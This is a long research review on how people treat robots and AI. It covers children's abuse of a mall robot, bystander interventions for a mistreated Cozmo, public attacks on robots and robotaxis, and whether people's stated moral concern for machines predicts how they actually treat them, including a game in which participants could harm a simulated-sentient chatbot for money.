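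Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots* (2015) quotes the researchers' broad definition of abuse, which covers frequently repeated offenses, in words or actions, against the robot's role or its humanlike characteristics. Under this definition, a child who stubbornly stood in Robovie's way was abusing it, even without touching it. The researchers counted kicking, punching and bending the joints of its arms or head as serious abuse.

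Abuse happened mainly when children were in groups and no adults were nearby. Brščić and colleagues used this pattern to predict the robot's risk of abuse from how long an interaction had lasted, how crowded the area was and whether the people nearby were taller than 1.4 meters. When the risk was high, the robot moved toward a taller person or a busier area, which reduced abuse in the mall. The children presumably behaved better because of supervision, not because they felt more moral concern for the robot.

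Other children also seem to influence how a child treats a robot. Researchers later coded 12 hours of video showing 522 children near a robot and found that children were more likely to abuse it physically when another child was doing so. In a larger set of recordings, abuse tended to be more serious when others encouraged it. These correlations don't prove that the children copied each other, because friends who visit a mall together may already be alike.

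### What the children said about the robot's feelings

Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues obtained 23 valid interviews with children aged 5 to 9 who had seriously abused the robot. According to IEEE Spectrum, 74% described the robot as humanlike and only 13% as machinelike, which would be 17 and three children. Half said their behavior was "stressful or painful" for the robot. Most had abused it because they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed doing so. Reviewing this research in *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*, Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018) add that children may also bully robots because others are doing it.

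These interviews are the most direct evidence that people can attribute feelings to a robot and abuse it anyway. But it is unclear what the children meant. Nomura and colleagues also summarize the result by saying that about half of the children believed the robot could perceive the abuse. A child might think that Robovie can detect a kick, as an automatic door detects a person, without thinking that the kick hurts. Because the sample was only 23 children, the true share who believe this among children who abuse robots could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

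The interviewer may have influenced the answers too. Young children are often biased toward particular answers, and *Three and 4 year old childrens response tendencies to various interviewers* (2016) discusses earlier work suggesting that this bias may depend on the interviewer's social position. The mall children were a little older, but an adult was questioning them about something they had just done wrong. If asked whether the robot was in pain, a child may have said yes because that seemed to be the right answer, or no to avoid trouble. These biases would have opposite effects, so we can't tell whether half is too high or too low.

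Researchers also interviewed the children after the abuse. Some may never have wondered whether Robovie could suffer until an adult asked, in which case they were not ignoring its suffering when they kicked it. Interviewing children before leaving them alone with the robot could reduce this problem, although the interview itself might make them gentler.

Nomura and colleagues interviewed only children who had abused the robot. Even if we take every answer at face value, the interviews can't show whether children who believe a robot has feelings are less likely to abuse it. That depends on how many of the children who left the robot alone also thought it could suffer. The belief would go along with much gentler behavior if 80% of them did, but with more abuse if only 20% did.

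The second possibility is plausible, because a child who wants to see a reaction needs a robot that reacts. Keisuke Nishiwaki and colleagues tested three kinds of angry behavior in a robot whose path children were blocking. The children obstructed the robot less often when it showed "furious" anger, but not when it showed quiet anger or scolded them. The furious robot may have frightened them, or they may have believed only then that it really minded.

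Children can be gentler with a machine when an adult is watching. IEEE Spectrum describes an informal demonstration by the radio show *Radiolab*, in which children held a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby, a furry talking toy robot, upside down. They held the doll for a long time but quickly let go of the hamster. The Furby made loud protesting noises, and the children said they worried about hurting it even though they knew it was a toy. The children in the mall may have thought of Robovie in much the same way, but they were with friends and nobody was supervising them.

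### Watching someone abuse a toy robot

Tan and colleagues staged the abuse of a robot in front of 48 adults who had grown up in the United States. Each participant sat beside a young man who secretly worked for the researchers. The two took turns being tested on Braille letters while Cozmo, a small toy robot with an expressive face, watched from behind a tablet. The experimenter then left the room so her authority would not affect what participants did.

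The man kept making mistakes and blaming Cozmo. At first he only insulted it, for example by calling it a "stupid toy." Later he lifted it up, pushed its head down, shook it and finally knocked it over. With a third of the participants, Cozmo ignored the abuse. With another third, it acted sad, then lowered its head and stopped responding for 15 seconds. With the rest, it acted sad at first and angry later. The researchers also varied whether Cozmo seemed pleased or sad about people's test results or ignored them.

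No participant explicitly told the man to stop, but 27 of the 48 said something that discouraged the abuse, such as asking why he was angry. Forty-five stood Cozmo up again after he knocked it over. Thirty-eight did so in front of him, after about seven seconds on average, and the other seven waited until he had gone. For comparison, Tan and colleagues cite research in which peers stepped in during 20 to 25% of bullying episodes between people, though setting a toy upright takes much less courage than confronting a bully.

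In a survey afterward, 27 participants said they had intervened. This happens to be the same as the number who had spoken up, but they were not the same people:

| What they did on video | Said they had intervened (27 people) | Said they had not (21 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Said something to discourage the abuse | 16 | 9 |
| Stood the robot up again | 26 | 19 |

(The figure of 26 comes from subtracting 19 from the total of 45. The breakdown of comments accounts for only 25 of the 27 people who made one.)

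Much of the mismatch comes from different ideas of what counts as intervening. Ten people said they had intervened, although they had not made a discouraging comment or moved or touched the robot during the abuse. At least nine of them had stood it back up and may have counted that as intervening, while 19 others who did the same did not. A survey alone would therefore have been a poor measure of who had helped.

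More participants said they had intervened when Cozmo reacted to their test answers than when it did not (17 of 24 versus 10 of 24), but fewer moved it during the task (four versus 12). Tan and colleagues suggest that people felt free to move the unresponsive robot away from the man because it seemed to have no role in the task. The evidence for both differences is only moderately strong (p = .042 and p = .03).

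Cozmo's reaction to abuse affected people's judgments more clearly than their behavior. Participants rated the verbal mistreatment at 6.6 out of 7 if the robot had shut down, and at about 5.1 if it had ignored the abuse or become angry, although the man used the same script each time. They also reported more distress when it shut down than when it reacted emotionally. The researchers found no significant effect on whether people stepped in, but they could have detected only a large effect, because there were only 16 people per reaction and nearly everyone set the robot upright.

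### Why people helped or held back

Participants explained why they had intervened or stood Cozmo up, and coders found 18 answers that mentioned feeling bad for the robot. In 11 answers, participants said the treatment didn't seem right; one said Cozmo "didn't deserve to get knocked over." But 14 answers were about wanting the robot to work, 10 about the success of the experiment, 9 about avoiding damage and 6 about keeping things orderly. One participant wrote, "I don't have robot repair money." Helping a robot is therefore no better a sign of moral concern than hesitating to hit one, unless we also know the reason.

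Doing nothing is just as hard to interpret. Five of those who said they had not intervened saw no good reason to, and one called Cozmo "just a toy." But another five thought it wasn't their place to tell someone how to behave, and three didn't want to correct a stranger, though one of these three felt that the man shouldn't have knocked the robot down. Another participant was afraid of "being judged for caring about the robot." These people did less for Cozmo than they thought was right because they worried about what a human would think, much as participants in the Pepper experiment gave way to the experimenter.

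Kahn and colleagues found a wider gap among children. The children almost never spoke up while an adult put Robovie in the closet, but just over half objected in the interview afterward. Tan and colleagues' participants faced someone who seemed to have no more authority than they did, which may have made it easier to comment.

In *Prompting Prosocial Human Interventions in Response to Robot Mistreatment* (2020), Joe Connolly and colleagues tested whether other robots could encourage people to step in. Thirty participants each built structures from blocks with three Cozmo robots and a researcher posing as a participant. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?*, one Cozmo made mistakes, and the researcher called it stupid, pushed its head down, shook it and threw it across the table. The robot made a sad face each time and shut down for ten seconds. For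 half the participants, the other two robots turned toward it and looked sad as well, while for the rest they did nothing.

Participants were more likely to intervene when the other robots looked sad. 4k-soft's *People Are More Likely To Empathize With Robots That Display Emotions*, a brief article that draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says nine of the 15 people in that group did so. IEEE Spectrum gives no figure for the other group but lists nine reasons its members gave for not intervening. If each reason came from a different person, at most six of the 15 intervened. Interventions ranged from physically interrupting the abuse to telling the robot, "It's OK yellow." Unlike in the earlier study, some people told the abuser to stop, as Yale Daily News reports, while others changed the task so that the robot couldn't make another mistake.

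The two groups behaved differently but gave similar survey answers. Participants who saw the sad robots did not report more empathy for the abused robot than the other group did, or think that the researcher had mistreated it more. Connolly and colleagues suggest that people may have felt empathy without realizing it, or may have taken the other robots' silence as a sign that they should not intervene. A simpler possibility is that the researcher's own remark caused the difference in behavior. When the robots looked sad, the researcher pointed out that they "looked sad for him," which invited participants to comment. Ruling this out would require repeating the experiment without the remark.

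A robot can also lose people's sympathy. In a pilot version, the clumsy Cozmo destroyed something the participant had helped build. One participant mildly mistreated the robot after watching the researcher abuse it.

### Condemning abuse on video

*Whether We Care, How We Reason* reports how 201 people recruited online each judged one of three videos, about 35 seconds long, of robots being mistreated. In one, a person tore the legs off a spiderlike robot one by one. In the other two, people laughed at a two-legged robot, kicked it and pushed it over. One was a Unitree G1, which has a human shape, and the other was more mechanical.

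Viewers were about 1.1 points less angry about the dismembered robot than about either of the two-legged robots, and their anger did not differ significantly between those two. The researchers conclude that humanlike design determines whether people extend moral consideration to a robot. But the videos also showed different acts. Several viewers thought the legs were being removed to test how many the robot could lose and still walk, whereas the laughter in the other videos made the kicking look like bullying. Filming the same act with all three robots would show whether the design or the act mattered.

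*Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, an earlier paper by mostly the same team, has the same number of viewers and the same three robots. It probably uses the same data, so it shouldn't count as independent support.

The researchers also split viewers into two halves by how much more they valued care and fairness than loyalty, authority and purity. In both halves, most viewers of the spiderlike robot rejected special legal protection for robots, and some pointed out that property law already covers them. Among viewers of the two-legged robots, roughly 40% of the half that put relatively more weight on loyalty, authority and purity supported some protection. Many in the half that put relatively more weight on care and fairness would support it only if robots became sentient or joined families at home.

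Much of the condemnation was about the people doing the kicking. One viewer asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Such criticism need not reflect concern for the machine, and the same is true of objections to insulting a voice assistant. *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) found no significant difference in how immoral people judged the same abuse of a human and a robot across 16 video clips. This may be partly because viewers were mainly judging the attacker, so it mattered less whether the victim was a human or a robot.

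Distress at such videos can likewise depend on the viewer. Garcia and colleagues (2022) showed 417 people an abusive interaction in which the victim was either a human actor or a Nao robot. How distressed viewers felt was related to their gender, experience of victimization and social attitudes, and to whether the victim seemed masculine or feminine. The researchers don't list whether the victim was human among these factors.

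Viewers can condemn abuse in a video without confronting anyone, but Tan and colleagues' participants were in the room with the abuser. On average, they rated the physical mistreatment of Cozmo at 5.9 out of 7, but none told the man directly to stop. Even imagining the confrontation may make people less willing to help. In *Can Robots Be Bullied?* (Sanoubari, Young and colleagues, 2021), most participants described the bullying of both humans and robots as wrong, but they were less willing to intervene for a robot. Their choices were hypothetical, however.

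### hitchBOT, robotaxis and their owners

In 2015, vandals in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a Canadian robot that had traveled thousands of miles by asking strangers for rides. IEEE Spectrum reports that the attackers were apparently adults and that the public responded with an outpouring of support. The people who mourned hitchBOT were not the people who destroyed it, so the episode shows that people disagree or behave differently, but not that anyone acted against their own beliefs.

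hitchBOT's end also says little about how people usually treat robots. Suppose only one person in 1,000 would destroy such a robot if they came across it alone. After 1,000 encounters of this kind, the chance that someone would have destroyed it is about 63%. A robot that depends on every stranger will probably meet a vandal eventually, even if nearly everyone is kind.

People have attacked other machines in public places too. Tan and colleagues mention a man who kicked and damaged a robot in a Japanese store, and another who knocked over a security robot in Silicon Valley. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed an empty Waymo robotaxi and set it on fire. In June 2025, people burned several Waymo cars in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. With delivery robots, people more often do milder things, such as standing in their way to see what happens.

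Some of these attacks probably have more to do with a machine's owners, or with what it represents, than with the machine. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* suggests that driverless cars and factory robots can remind people of the jobs they may lose. Someone who burns a robotaxi for this reason may want to cost the company money and have no opinion about whether cars can be wronged. During a riot, the attacker may not care about the company either, since people also burn ordinary cars in riots, and a robotaxi has no driver to object.

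The article also reports an explanation from the cognitive neuroscientist Agnieszka Wykowska, who thinks people may ostracize robots as they ostracize members of another social group. This could apply to hitchBOT, which wasn't taking anyone's job. But it doesn't explain why so many strangers gave hitchBOT a lift, or why the children in Osaka hit Robovie even though most of them thought it was humanlike.

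Companies could reduce some attacks without knowing the motive. In *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?*, Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) propose letting people see others help delivery robots, so that helping seems normal. Their online experiment measured beliefs about such norms, not whether anyone later helped a robot on the street.

Researchers could test whether attackers object to the machine or to its owner by comparing attacks on similar machines with different owners. If people damage a company's delivery robots but leave alone an identical robot that belongs to a local school, they probably object to the company. If they attack both equally often, they may dislike the robots, or they may enjoy breaking things when nobody is there to stop them.

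## Whether stated concern predicts treatment

Many studies of how people treat machines compare what one group said with what another group did, or report only averages. They can show a gap, but not whether the people who express the most concern also treat machines best. Three earlier results come closest to an answer. After Nao's plea, people with less negative attitudes toward robots hesitated longer before switching it off. More compassionate people waited longer before hitting a toy robot. And about half of the interviewed children who had abused a robot in a mall said the abuse was stressful or painful for it.

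None of these results relates a person's concern for machines to how that person later treated one. The two questionnaires measured other attitudes and traits, and the interviews came after the abuse.

### What a fair test would require

In a fair test, researchers would first ask people how much the treatment of machines matters morally. A few weeks later, they would give the same people a chance to harm or spare a machine. The delay is important because someone who has just called it wrong to harm a robot may spare one to seem consistent. Mixing the questions with others on unrelated subjects would also help keep participants from connecting the two sessions.

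The questions should concern the same machine and act as the later test, following the principle of compatibility. But a question that matches the act too closely, such as "Would you switch off this robot if it begged you not to?", measures people's predictions of their own behavior rather than their moral views. A better item is "It is wrong to switch off a robot that asks to stay on." Researchers could also include a broad statement, such as "Robots deserve moral consideration," to see how much worse it predicts the act.

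Participants should also have to give something up to spare the machine. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, suggests that a critical test of how real AI sentience seems to people is whether they would make tangible sacrifices for an AI, such as giving up resources meant for themselves. A pilot study could find the size of sacrifice at which about half of participants spare the machine, since a questionnaire can't predict behavior that hardly varies.

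### How many participants it would need

The required sample size depends on how strong a correlation the researchers want to detect. The usual calculation converts the correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). An estimate of z from n people has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For an 80% chance of detecting the correlation in a two-tailed test at the 5% level, researchers need about (2.80/z)² + 3 people.

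This gives 85 people for a correlation of .3 and 194 for a correlation of .2. If concern for machines predicted conduct only as well as the general attitudes in Kraus's meta-analysis (.13), the test would need about 460. The same formula shows how strong a correlation each of the existing laboratory studies could have detected, if its researchers had measured moral concern beforehand:

| Experiment | Participants | Smallest correlation with an 80% chance of detection |
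|---|---|---|
| Shocking the Lego robot | 20 | .59 |
| Shocking the virtual woman (visible group) | 23 | .56 |
| Destroying the Microbug | 25 | .54 |
| Switching off the iCat | 38 | .44 |
| Seeing someone abuse Cozmo (first study) | 48 | .39 |
| Standing up to hit Pepper | 77 | .31 |
| Switching off Nao | 85 | .30 |
| Hitting the Hexbug | 101 | .28 |

Only the last two samples are large enough to reliably detect a correlation of .3, and none is large enough for .2. In the Nao experiment, 43 people heard the plea, so a correlation among them would have had to be about .42 to have an 80% chance of detection. The small samples are not a mistake, because the researchers designed these experiments to compare groups, but they leave open whether a person's stated concern predicts how that person treats a robot.

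The table also understates how many people are needed in studies that record only whether someone refused. Suppose concern correlates at .3 with a person's underlying reluctance, and people refuse once their reluctance passes a certain level. Researchers would then need about 150 people instead of 85 if 30% refuse, as after Nao's plea, and about 450 if only 4% refuse, as with Pepper. Making refusal easier could therefore improve the test more than recruiting another hundred people.

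### Scales that predict other answers

The Moral Concern for Robot Scale, published in 2025, could serve as the questionnaire for such a test. Its own predictive test had 500 participants, more than enough to detect a correlation of .2, but they read vignettes and said how willing they would be to help. Checking whether one set of answers predicts another is useful for validating a questionnaire, but it doesn't show how high scorers treat a robot.

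The link to conduct is probably weaker. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) is mainly about language models, but it also reviews evidence that people's answers to a hypothetical moral problem diverge more from their behavior when the problem includes less context. A vignette of a few sentences leaves out most of what participants faced in the laboratory, such as the robot's voice, the weight of the mallet and the waiting experimenter. The paper also cites several studies in which professional ethicists behaved no more ethically than comparison groups, so even carefully considered moral views may have little influence on everyday conduct.

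No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared people's scores on a scale of moral concern for machines with their observed behavior toward one. Recent research on moral concern still relies heavily on questionnaires. For example, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) measured how people said they would treat a hypothetical AI assistant.

### Answers online and after meeting a robot

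Even what people say about a robot may depend on whether they have met it. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) ran two online experiments on the mind people perceive in the robot Nao, then combined them in a laboratory. In the first, 77 people saw a picture of Nao with a description that suggested either more or less of a mind. In the second, 62 people watched videos of Nao playing the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle. In the social version, Nao looked at its partner, gestured and talked about "we", while in the other it looked only at the game and always used the same phrases.

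In the third experiment, 99 students at Uppsala University read one of the descriptions, played the game with one version of Nao and then rated the robot. The table shows their average ratings of its mind on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the researchers varied | Online | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Description suggesting more or less mind | 2.79 vs. 2.14 | 2.50 vs. 2.31 |
| Social or non-social behavior | 2.39 vs. 1.79 | 2.50 vs. 2.31 |

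Both differences were statistically significant online, but neither was in person. Wallkötter and colleagues suggest that a real encounter gives people many other impressions to draw on, so each one counts for less. This is plausible, but their direct tests of whether the effects were smaller in person were not significant (p = .069 for the description and .107 for the behavior). The laboratory data are compatible with no difference, but also with a difference of about half a point, close to the online results.

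The experiments also differed in other ways. The online participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and took about five minutes, while the students spent about 25 minutes in a laboratory. The students rated Nao only after playing a whole game, and may have forgotten some of the description by then. Still, the results suggest that a description that changes survey answers may not have the same effect on people facing a robot.

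The students also completed a version of the Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots scale, an earlier questionnaire by Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues. It had 30 statements, each beginning "I would." Neither the description nor the robot's behavior had a detectable effect on the scores, and the averages for the two descriptions were almost identical (5.12 and 5.13). The online participants did not answer this questionnaire, so the experiments can't show whether moral concern is also easier to change online.

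Students who perceived more of a mind in Nao expressed more moral concern for it (r = .41). But they answered both questionnaires in one sitting and had no chance to harm or help the robot. A fair test could repeat this session, then invite the students back some weeks later to decide what happens to Nao. Attitudes based on direct experience generally predict behavior better, so having already met the robot should make the students' answers better predictors.

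Another problem with surveys about future machines is that people have to imagine how they would react. In a study Caviola describes, he and Ladak asked participants to imagine a one-hour video call in the year 2200 with Emma, a warm and friendly colleague. Emma turns out to be an AI, and experts unanimously agree that she has real feelings. Even so, 70% of participants attributed more sentience (the capacity for experiences such as happiness and suffering) to an ant than to Emma.

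Another survey asked 750 Americans a more abstract question about when AI might have subjective experience, and the median answer gave a 50% chance by 2050. Caviola considers it very plausible that attitudes will shift once people interact with more humanlike systems, and notes that people are poor at predicting their emotional responses. Someone who sincerely dismisses Emma in a survey might therefore treat her quite well after talking with her for an hour.

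### The AI Harm Game

The closest thing to a fair test is a game in which people can hurt an AI for money. In *Reluctance to Harm AI*, 394 online participants played three rounds with GPT-4, which was told to simulate sentience. In each round, they could "harm" the AI for a small bonus or refrain. If they harmed it, the AI described its pain at length and begged them to stop. If they refrained, it expressed gratitude and relief.

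Participants harmed the AI in 1.8 of the three rounds on average, so they gave up the bonus about 40% of the time. In a later version, *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played with GPT-4o and harmed it in 1.4 rounds on average. They gave up the bonus slightly more than half the time, even though most doubted that an AI can suffer. The game offers real money and leaves participants free to choose, unlike the experiments with the Lego robot and the Microbug.

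The simulated suffering also makes participants' choices harder to interpret. Someone may choose harm in the first round to see what the AI will write, or avoid it because they don't want to read a long description of pain. In the later version, participants became less willing to harm the AI as the game went on, perhaps because they felt worse about it each time or because they had satisfied their curiosity.

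Women and older people were more reluctant to harm the AI, while people who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing. Neither personality scale measures attitudes toward machines. Selfish people may have harmed the AI more often because the bonus mattered more to them, even if they cared no less about the AI than others did.

Other studies give some reason to suspect a link between stated concern and conduct. Among the students who played with Nao, women expressed more moral concern for the robot. In a Japanese study of 129 people, those who scored higher on psychopathy attributed fewer moral rights to a robot. The same kinds of people seem to express more concern in one study and do less harm in another. But this could produce only a weak correlation between concern and harm. If psychopathy correlated at –.3 with concern and at .3 with harming an AI, that alone would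 create a correlation of only –.09. Sex differences are also inconsistent, since women in the Microbug experiment struck the robot more often than men did.

The first version of the game could have tested more directly whether beliefs about machines predict behavior. Before playing, participants rated the AI's capacity to suffer from 0 to 100. With 394 people, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as about .14. Caviola reports the average rating, 9.5, but not whether people who gave higher ratings harmed the AI less often. Even that analysis would have been limited, because most ratings must have been close to zero, which makes it hard to tell participants apart, and because thinking that an AI might suffer is not quite the same as thinking that its treatment matters.

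### How conduct can change belief

The average rating of the AI's capacity to suffer rose from 9.5 before the game to 15.1 after it. Participants read pages of complaints or gratitude between the two ratings, which may explain the increase. Some may also have adjusted their beliefs to fit how they had acted. A person who has given up money to spare an AI has a reason to think it could have suffered, since otherwise the sacrifice was pointless.

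If behavior can shape belief, a correlation between the two doesn't show that concern guides behavior. People who are polite to their chatbots and say that chatbots deserve consideration may have formed this view through months of saying "please." Measuring concern before the act avoids this problem, as long as participants don't already have a long history with the machine.

Seeing someone else mistreat a machine may have a similar effect. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) describes four experiments from 2013 in which Ward, Olsen and Wegner found that people attributed more of a mind to a robot, a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state after learning that someone had intentionally harmed them. They called this effect the "harm-made mind." They reasoned that people understand a moral act as having two parties, one who acts and one who suffers or benefits. When someone does something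 that looks cruel, observers therefore fill in the missing victim by assuming that the target can feel pain.

Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, repeated the robot experiment online with 429 people, then ran a revised version with 677. Participants read about a robot named George and a Dr. Richardson, who either regularly oiled George's circuits or stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. Some read that George could detect and show emotions, and others that it could not. They then rated their agreement that George could feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

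| Robot | Experiment | Harmed | Not harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows emotions | First | 2.95 | 2.61 |
| Shows emotions | Second | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| No emotional abilities | First | 2.09 | 1.84 |
| No emotional abilities | Second | 1.57 | 1.34 |

In both experiments, participants rated George as slightly more able to feel pain when it was harmed. But all the averages were well below the midpoint of 4, so most participants still disagreed that it could feel pain. George's emotional abilities affected these ratings more than harm did. Harm also had a much smaller effect than in the 2013 study, as it did in other recent replications.

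The results for George's other mental capacities are harder to interpret. Overall, harm made no detectable difference to participants' ratings of 18 other capacities, such as fear, joy and planning. Wieringa and colleagues then used a statistical model to separate two effects of harm on perceived experience. Harm seemed to raise ratings of the other feelings by way of pain, because people who believed more in George's pain also believed more in its other feelings. But among people who gave the same pain rating, those who had read about harm rated the other feelings lower. The two effects were about +0.15 and –0.19 points on the seven-point scale in the first experiment, and +0.25 and –0.22 in the second.

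Wieringa and colleagues suggest that people both humanize a victimized robot and dehumanize it, perhaps to justify the harm. Another explanation is that harm affected only the pain ratings. Suppose reading about the scalpel raises everyone's pain rating by half a point. Someone who rates George's pain at 2 after reading about the scalpel would otherwise have rated it 1.5, and so is more skeptical about robots than someone who gives a 2 after reading about the oiling. Comparing people with equal pain ratings would therefore compare more skeptical people who read about the scalpel with less skeptical people who read about the oiling. Harm would appear to reduce the robot's other feelings even if it had no effect on them, and the apparent humanizing and dehumanizing effects would roughly cancel out, as they did in the study.

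The data therefore don't establish that harm makes people deny a robot's mind. The participants also had little to justify, because Dr. Richardson used the scalpel. Similarly, the people who read about mining robots in the study by De Freitas and colleagues hadn't sent any into the mines. People who have hurt a machine themselves have a stronger motive to deny its mind.

Helping a robot may change beliefs too, at least when people imagine doing it themselves. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) asked 129 people in Japan to imagine that a relative's humanlike housework robot had broken down. In the four versions of the scenario, the participant repaired the robot, only moved it to the next room, watched the relative repair it, or watched the relative move it.

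People who imagined repairing the robot themselves rated it more capable of feeling pleasure than those who imagined moving it. They also attributed more moral rights to it and were more reluctant to throw it away while it still worked, but no more reluctant to hit it with a bat. Imagining the relative doing the repair had no detectable effect on any of these answers, yet a later paper, *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), cites the study as evidence that observing help increases moral consideration.

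The robot ended up in working order whether readers imagined helping or watching, so its usefulness alone can't explain why only the imagined repairers valued it more. They may have credited it with pleasure, as Tanibe and colleagues think, or become attached to something they had worked on, as people do to a bicycle they have fixed. The evidence is modest, since each version had only about 32 readers, most of them acquaintances of the researchers and their assistants. For moral rights, the difference between helping and watching was only marginally significant. Nobody actually repaired a robot, so the study shows only how imagined conduct affects stated concern.

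### Sparing a machine without granting it moral standing

Even a large, well-timed test might find only a weak correlation if people have reasons to spare machines that the questionnaire doesn't cover. Caviola reports that many participants who held back in the first harm game explained that harming the AI was "just wrong," a sign of bad character, or evidence of a broader tendency to harm others. None of these reasons requires the AI to have moral standing, and the last two are about the person doing the harm.

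People who give such reasons express concern about how we treat machines. They would agree that it is wrong to hurt an AI for a few cents, but might reject the statement that AI deserves moral consideration for its own sake. Researchers who measured only agreement with the second statement would class these people as unconcerned and wrongly predict that they would harm the AI. A fair test should therefore measure the two views separately. If only the view that hurting an AI is wrong predicts conduct, that would suggest that people spare machines mainly for reasons other than the machines' own good.

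The experiments with George offer some support for this. Participants found it much more plausible that the robot could feel pain if it could show emotions, but they condemned stabbing it about equally either way. The small differences in condemnation were in the direction Wieringa and colleagues had expected but not statistically significant. If people had objected mainly to George's suffering, its emotional abilities should have made more difference to how wrong the stabbing seemed.

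People who expect to be judged for harming a robot have another reason to treat it gently in company, even if they don't care about it. Participants thought Dr. Richardson was much less kind and helpful in general if he harmed George than if he took care of it. That may partly reflect his motives, since in the first experiment he stabbed the robot out of envy of its creator. Concern for reputation can also work against the robot, as it did for one witness to the abuse of Cozmo who was afraid of being judged for caring about it.

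Worry about damaging property explains some of the restraint toward Pepper and Cozmo, but it can't explain much of the restraint in the harm game, where participants lost money by sparing the AI and would have broken nothing by harming it. They were also alone at their computers, so they had less reason to worry about what others would think, though they knew researchers would see their choices.

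Habit is harder to rule out. If people spare the AI because they are used to responding kindly to pleas, they should do so less often when they must decide before it says anything, or wait a minute before choosing. Concern about one's own character should last through the wait and might grow. People who are concerned for the AI itself should also spare one that never complains, such as a background system that cannot address them.

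Caviola also points out that people may believe something is sentient and still give it little moral weight, as many do with animals. Such a person could rate an AI's capacity to suffer at 90 out of 100 and harm it in every round. That behavior would be evidence against using beliefs about suffering to predict treatment, but not a gap between stated concern and conduct, because the person never said the AI's suffering mattered.
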